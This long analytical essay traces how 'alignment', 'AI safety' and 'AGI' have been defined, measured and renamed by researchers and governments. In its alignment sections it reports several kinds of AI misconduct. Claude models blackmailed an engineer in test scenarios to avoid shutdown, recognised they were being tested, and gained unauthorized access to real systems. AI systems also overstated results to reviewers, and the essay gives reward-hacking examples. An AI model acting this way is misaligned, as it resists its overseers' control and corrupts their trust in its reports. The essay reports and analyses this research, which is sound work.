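Ouyang and colleagues also said that they had aligned the model with the preferences of the contractors, researchers and customers involved, not with "human values" in any broader sense. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the prompts came from customers on a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

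### An empty signifier

Other writers were less careful. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) described alignment as "a set of techniques now in broad use" and complained that people in technology circles confused it with safety. The word had come to mean a method, but people still approved of it as if it meant a goal.

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) explains the appeal of "alignment" using a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed referent, so groups with different aims can rally around it while giving it different meanings. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but Kirk and colleagues found that researchers wanted to align it with different things, including people's standards, motives, intentions, goals, expectations, and revealed, stated or idealized preferences.

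Before researchers can train a model to be "aligned", someone has to decide which qualities to collect judgements about and what those qualities mean. Kirk and colleagues sorted existing datasets by these two decisions. The examples in the table are theirs.

| | Researchers define the quality in guidelines | Raters interpret it for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A broad goal | Raters pick the best summary, following a detailed account of what makes a summary good | Internet users say which of two chatbots gave the better answer |
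| Named qualities | Raters judge how informative an answer is, after a video and detailed instructions | Crowdworkers decide what counts as "helpful" and "harmless" |

Anthropic's HHH data belongs in the bottom right cell because the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. Kirk and colleagues warned that this approach can hide who decides what the words mean. A small group of mostly American crowdworkers may settle what "harmless" means for users everywhere, and one widely used dataset of this kind was built without regard to who its raters were. Kirk and colleagues did not favor any cell, but they wanted researchers to report which one their work belonged in.

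Ouyang and colleagues defined what they measured and said whose judgements they used, and Kirk and colleagues praised them for it, so "empty" is too strong a word for the technical papers. The criticism applies better to slogans, and to readers who treat a result about 40 contractors as a result about humanity. Kirk and colleagues also found an evaluation in which raters judged how far an edited answer improved "alignment with human values", with no definition of the phrase.

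### Benchmarks that track general ability

If "alignment" names a separate property, a test of it should measure something other than general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for a range of safety tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability score and their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

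| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a judging model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
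| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The two alignment tests were MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the alignment tests looked much like additional tests of ability. About half of all the safety tests had this problem. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. In one example they give, Google DeepMind reported a model's score on one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part only to check question answering.

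This does not mean that alignment training only makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues compared different models with each other, whereas Ouyang and colleagues compared models before and after the training. The preference for a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters cannot be due to its size. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which combines accuracy with how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers can reasonably use it to compare techniques on one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy. The same criticism applies when a company calls its new, larger model "more aligned" because users prefer it.

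Their evidence also covers only what the tests measured in 2024. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, and neither alignment test was designed to detect a capable model with bad motives. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using arguments from alignment theory to guide machine learning work and rely on measurement instead. That conclusion goes further than their results, because a correlation can show that a test fails to isolate a danger, but researchers still need an argument about which dangers to test for.

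### Practice for a harder problem

Both companies' researchers anticipated the objection that they were working on an easier problem than the one "alignment" originally named. Askell and colleagues agreed that extremely capable systems might need qualitatively different methods, but they thought it best to align existing models first. If researchers succeeded, they could study how the methods worked as models grew. If they repeatedly failed, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive case for more caution in building larger models.

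Ouyang and colleagues added that work on real products gives clear feedback about what works, which earlier theoretical research had lacked. They pointed out that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems include RLHF. They acknowledged that researchers who take this approach do not directly face problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so its success with chatbots may not carry over to cases where they can't. *Returning to ARC*, a forum post, raises a related worry about methods that monitor AI systems or avoid rewarding them for seizing power. Even optimists typically expect these methods to fail once people cannot recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the post calls it plausible that all the methods will fail before AI becomes broadly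 superhuman.

The practice has been useful for exposing failures, as Askell and colleagues predicted. That is a reason to do the research, but it does not support calling the resulting models aligned in the 2014 sense of the word.

### Which training carries over

Anthropic found one such failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the training data. The "HHH mix" used in training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. The mix was named after the three words that Askell and colleagues had used to define alignment.

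The researchers tested remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it could reach a goal unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. It initially misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

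A quite different dataset worked as well with far less text. In it, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself is never tempted. Claude drafted these answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The advice dataset also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on the test scenarios did not improve results on such audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warned that it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

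In these experiments, alignment means a low rate of misbehaviour on a particular set of tests. The researchers acknowledged that a score of zero does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had recognized that they were tests.

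In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Here alignment is a disposition that should hold across situations, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of it. Lindsey added that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to Christiano's question about what an AI is trying to do. The team now has partial methods for investigating that question, and it considers them more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

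Kutasov's results and Lindsey's judgement are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalized badly. It is less clear how widely their better methods work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model in a similar way, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, before its final training. The effects mostly disappeared once the model had learned to reason at length, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores in realistic tests. But at Anthropic, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. The companies used different documents, models and tests, so these results do not settle whether the method works in general.

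### Faithfulness to human intent

OpenAI's public Model Spec also describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

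The foundation is close to intent alignment, and the treatment of instructions as a signal resembles Russell's idea that behaviour is evidence of what people value. But the full list is broader than either. A model that followed only its operator's intentions would help the waterworks director hide the contamination, whereas harm minimization and honesty count against helping. The Model Spec sets a standard for behaviour but does not measure it, so publishing the document does not show that any model meets the standard. OpenAI wants its models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case, and is exploring ways to teach them the reasons for its principles. Kutasov and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about teaching reasons, based on their experiments.

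Disagreements about whether current models are aligned partly reflect these different standards. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". If forced to choose, Hubinger would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. The unsolved problem in the title is aligning more capable future systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at AI systems' work. These systems sometimes convince reviewers that they have accomplished something when they have not, occasionally even when the reviewer is looking for that exact kind of cheating. Both observations could be correct, because a model could have admirable values on reflection and still overstate its results.

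### Effects on research agendas

The new meaning most clearly affected what researchers measured. Ouyang and colleagues cited the framework of Askell and colleagues as the basis for their own evaluation, so the link between the definition and a research decision is documented. Companies have since divided alignment into more specific categories. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes Claude training other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of "alignment failure", including violations of privacy. It found improvements in all ten without reducing the models' general capabilities, so this work avoids the main problem Ren and colleagues identified. The company still describes the success of alignment research as enormously difficult to measure.

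Developers also use the word to diagnose faults. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two "alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can investigate such issues and try to fix them one at a time, whereas alignment in the earlier sense was a single problem that researchers would either solve or fail to solve.

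Team names are harder to interpret. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its team's task as keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless" and developing Claude's persona. Product training and research on long-term risk therefore share a name and often the same staff. The names do not show whether this overlap has drawn researchers towards products or brought safety researchers' concerns into product development. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly train models on human data to suit their own products, and that their project differed because it aimed to advance alignment. Elsewhere the label has stayed broad. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports on a meeting of more than 300 researchers with talks on cybersecurity and governance as well as on interpretability and benchmarks.

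The evidence on funding is weakest. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers describe capabilities work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and that popular benchmarks influence where money goes. Both claims are plausible, but the paper measures test scores and has no data on grants. The call for applications that Wei Dai cited against Christiano shows that funders used a broad definition of alignment, but not that any project won or lost a grant because of the wording.

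## "AI safety": the boundary of a field and the renaming of institutes

"AI safety" is the name of a research field, and from 2023 governments also used it in the names of institutes and summits. Researchers disagree about which harms the field covers. Some would include a hiring program that favours men, while others study only the disasters that much more capable systems might cause. In 2025 the British and American governments each removed "safety" from their institute's name.

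### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early agenda, is about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design and illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

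- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
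- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could begin experiments on all of these with 2016 software. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. But if the penalty covers every difference from the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

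Deliberate misuse falls outside this definition because someone intended the harm. Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated it as separate work. Yet a biased hiring program could meet their definition of an accident, since its designer wanted good candidates and didn't intend the discrimination. The boundary here seems to reflect which researchers were already studying a problem rather than the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five categories with real cases, looking for difficulties that the categories missed.

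Amodei and colleagues also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They expected the same design problems to matter more as AI systems gained abilities and responsibilities.

Other people used "AI safety" for exactly those scenarios. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) divided research on the social risks of AI into three subfields, each concerned with a different danger: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for research on robots and other machines that work around people. The accidents it described were mainly physical mishaps, but the paper still assigned accidents, the whole subject of the 2016 agenda, to a subfield other than AI safety.

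### The Safety Conception

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broader boundary. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy, misinformation and economic harm as well as on terrorism and loss of control. The label matters to them because a discipline's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

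Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but do not follow it. They describe the mismatch using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they classify cases. For example, a library's rules may call a book overdue from the day after its return date (the manifest concept), while the librarians treat it as overdue only after a week (the operative concept).

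The evidence that the two diverge in AI safety comes mostly from how people describe the field:

- Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.
- Researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research in 2021 with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".
- The AI Alignment Forum gives as its foremost reason for existing that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced.
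- A 2024 study of the AI safety community found that its members were generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower idea the Catastrophic Conception and say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". The 2016 agenda was therefore an alternative to an existing meaning, and the field's focus did not simply shift from accidents to catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject an Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and so excludes most philosophical and policy work.

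This evidence does not fully support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim. Definitions and mission statements mainly show the manifest concept, which is what people believe the field to be. Finding the operative concept would require looking at decisions about particular cases, such as which papers reviewers reject as off topic or which applications funders decline to consider. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also count Amodei and colleagues among those who accept something like the Safety Conception, although the 2016 agenda covered only unintended harm and set fairness aside. The documents would fit equally well if AI researchers had several rival manifest concepts and described the field differently because they meant different things by "AI safety".

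### Choosing a concept by its purposes

The second half of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument uses conceptual engineering, which in their version means deciding what a concept is for and then choosing the concept that best serves that purpose. This half does not depend on what researchers now mean by "AI safety". They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's central research programmes belong together and helps to reduce the harm that AI causes.

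For the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research involves experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. If the field covered only future catastrophes, research on current models would count as safety research only with the added premise that its lessons will carry over to future models. If two teams ran nearly identical experiments, only the team that stated this premise would be doing safety research. The aim of preventing harm also connects projects that otherwise look unrelated, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and engineering work on detecting unusual inputs.

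For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In the first, people rank projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments consult experts according to their knowledge of harm prevention. The second community considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. These last two routinely ignore some useful projects, so they will probably prevent less harm. A company could also claim to worry about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation, a form of the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues studied in benchmarks.

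Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same venues. They also recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders be open to projects that never mention catastrophe.

### Can a field cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer two versions of the objection that a field covering every harm from AI has no focus. The first is that their definition is so broad as to be trivial. They reply that plenty of ethical work on AI is not about reducing harm. Their definition excludes the questions of whether an institution has legitimate authority to use an algorithm, how people harmed by AI can obtain justice, and how AI might support new forms of political representation. The second is that research on catastrophes would lose priority. They reply that it would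 lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not.

That answer assumes people can compare the merits of very different projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that exist. If a funder has to choose between a measured reduction in hate speech and a small, uncertain reduction in the chance of losing control of some future system, it may well choose the measured one even if the other is worth more. Research on catastrophic harms could then lose funding in a merged field even though no one had judged it less valuable.

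The comparison of communities has a related weakness. The first community does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as ranking projects by merit, but no definition can guarantee that, and the members of a broad field can follow fashion instead. A narrow field does little damage if researchers on other harms have their own funders and their own access to ministers. The argument against the Catastrophic Conception is strongest where those researchers lack either, for instance where a government appoints only people who study catastrophes to its single advisory body on AI.

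Christiano objected to the broad meaning of "alignment" partly because it included problems that needed quite different approaches, and the same objection applies to a broad meaning of "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the complaints that keep the safety and ethics communities apart. Critics of safety research argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalized groups. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Putting both groups under one name would not resolve either complaint.

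The Safety Conception therefore seems more convincing as a name for a broad area than as a plan for organizing it. Medicine covers every disease, but cancer specialists still have their own journals. Merging teams and conferences would require evidence that mixed groups do better work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it plausible that people with broader social and technical expertise would bring new insights, including about catastrophic risks, but they do not test this.

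### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics by reading surveys of each field. They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

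Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords. Papers that scored 1 counted as "pure" safety, those that scored 0 as "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and only 9.5% mixed.

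Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, excluding anyone with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same community. If the two communities were the same size and their members chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%.

This figure is hard to interpret because Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned authors with mixed records to either safety or ethics, and they do not explain how. The result could depend heavily on that choice, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. The percentages for the whole network (83.1%), safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are exactly consistent with one another if every collaboration counted was between people in those two groups, with no mixed category. But an author with only safety papers and an author with only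 ethics papers could not have written a paper together, because under the scoring rule their joint paper would have to score both 1 and 0.

Their other results suggest a real but smaller gap. They checked them against a network with the same links but randomly shuffled labels.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shortest safety–ethics connections that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
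| Share that pass through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps of co-authorship | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people. It does, but the dependence is nearly as strong when the labels are meaningless, so most of it comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody. The five-step measure is better evidence of separation, but ethics authors were slightly less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0% of pairs) than of safety authors (16.9%).

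The study can show little about the effect of labels, because it sorted papers by their vocabulary. It counted "jailbreaking", "honesty" and "interpretability" as safety keywords, and "hate speech", "misinformation" and "transparency" as ethics keywords. Two teams that studied the same fault in the same model could have been sorted into different groups because of how they wrote about it. The numbers do support the claim that people who use different words tend to have different co-authors. This might be because the labels divide them, or because they trained in different departments and apply to different funders. A better test would sort papers by the harm or technique they examined, and then look at which terms they used for it.

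### What governments first meant by "safety"

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it held an international summit on AI safety, and the American government announced its own. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce.

Both institutes began with a broad idea of safety. The British institute's founding plan covered AI's usefulness for weapons and cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, the danger of losing control of them, and effects on society such as bias and manipulation. The American institute's stated purpose, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, was to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Its officials spoke of risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security.

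Their main test results were narrower. An account of the British institute's early work in February 2024 mentioned racially biased pictures from image generators, but the results the institute published that May covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, AI agents, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. The two institutes' joint test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. Most of this work concerned people who might deliberately misuse a model, and Amodei and colleagues would have called much of it security.

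### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

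The same announcement did change the institute's work, which would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, which would study how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. In a written statement that day, he added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). "Security" ordinarily means protection against an attacker, but Kyle was also using it for a danger that needs no human attacker, so research on loss of control could stay within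 the institute's remit.

Critics objected that the new name left out some concerns and might make room for military uses of AI. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military use of frontier AI, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses of their own. The warning is reasonable, but the announcement gave the laboratory a role in assessing risks and did not mention military deployment of AI.

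The institute's later research does not exactly match either Kyle's assurance or TechRadar's worry. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page featured a comparison of models' hacking abilities. The institute had found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The page also featured a study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. The founding plan had listed persuasion as one of AI's effects on society, so this part of the "safety" agenda survived.

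The word is still used in Britain too. The AI Security Institute's home page still describes the goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, titled an October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The institute's mission statement on the government's website refers to the risks of advanced AI in general and does not mention security.

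### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement (US Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

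The center's list of tasks is clearer than Lutnick's reasons. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with adversaries' systems, and check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. The center became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and it was to represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation.

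| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the remit | Bias | Risks to individual rights |
| Continued | Tests for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, persuasion | Tests for weapons and cyberattacks, voluntary agreements with developers |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse | Assessments of adversaries' AI, contact point for industry, opposition to foreign regulation |

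A month after the announcement, Carvao argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. They were describing different parts of the office's remit. The testing of dangerous capabilities continued, which supports MacKenzie, but the renamed office also speaks for American industry against foreign rules, which is a different purpose from understanding and reducing risks.

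The center's later work reflects both. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first product of the company's partnership with the center.

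By then it was becoming harder to compare the center's remit with its research. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The same investigation found that the center's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). These changes may affect the center's work more than its name does.

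### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The word "safety" disappeared from the names of international AI summits even earlier. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. A meeting in Seoul in May 2024 had no theme word in its title, but the companies that attended signed "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

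The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government said it refused because the text did not deal adequately with national security. According to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the refusal added to a controversy over whether Britain was losing interest in AI safety, and Kyle renamed the institute a few days later.

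At the Paris summit, US vice-president JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He used "safety" mainly to mean a policy of caution, which he rejected, rather than a field of research. The theme of the summit in India was "people, planet and progress", which gave more room to economic development and access to AI.

Each summit's host chose both its name and its agenda, so the names are poor evidence of cause and effect. They do show that governments with different aims no longer wanted "safety" as a shared heading. The word remained in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Bletchley summit commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. A new edition came out shortly before each of the two later summits.

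### Did the names change the work?

The order of events suggests that the new names mostly reflected changes that officials had already made or were making. The British institute's May 2024 results included no tests for bias, nine months before Kyle excluded bias from its focus. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe AI. *Wired* reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the US institute's outside research partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Lutnick did not change the institute's name until June.

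Some tasks began when the institutes were renamed, such as the work on criminal misuse in Britain and the opposition to foreign regulation in the United States. But the new names did not lead to these tasks, because the same ministers chose both together. Kyle could have set up the criminal misuse team within an AI Safety Institute, because the old remit already covered misuse.

A new name may also affect research more slowly, because people who want to work on discrimination may not apply to a security institute and staff may stop proposing projects that sound out of place. Showing this would require the institutes' records of applications and rejected proposals from before and after the renaming. The clearest documented effect on research so far comes from the sentence about bias in the British announcement, and that sentence would have had the same effect under the old name.

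### "Super Intelligence"

After dropping "safety" from the institute's name, the American government also replaced "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to use "super intelligence" instead, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in under two years.

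Officials have also applied the term retroactively. The White House's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack". In November 2026 a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might have caused a nationwide grounding of flights, and he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought Mullin might have been joking.

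Terminologists settle a concept before they choose a term for it, but President Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" imposed the term first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of a term that agencies were already using. Bostrom and other writers on AI had used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, which they needed to distinguish from ordinary AI. Federal agencies now use nearly the same word for both, while the statutes that give them their powers still use "artificial intelligence".

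## "AGI": from a research label to competing tests

"AGI" began as a name for machines that nobody knew how to build. As AI systems improved, people proposed several incompatible tests for whether a particular system qualified.

### A contrast with narrow AI

The researcher Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He defined it as AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition in full. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes it without the words "industrial or military", so its readers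 would not learn that AGI was first defined partly by its military use.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently when Ben Goertzel, a former employer, needed a title for a book. They wanted a name for the field's original ambition, because people by then called chess programs and spam filters "AI". According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, they had already rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) explained why he preferred the new term to "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had used for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. "AGI" did not commit anyone to that claim. Goertzel admitted that both "general" and "intelligence" are hard to define, and he did not love the term, but he thought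 it better than the alternatives. He did not learn of Gubrud's paper until a few years after Legg suggested the term.

The book defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems, including ones "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition does not mention people, but Legg and Goertzel also described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people.

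*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI by contrast with "today's AI systems that solve only narrow sets of tasks". For a long time, every existing system was clearly narrow, so the vague boundary did little harm. The label still helped to organize research. The review used it to bring together work on giving a machine the right goals and making sure it keeps those goals and lets people correct it.

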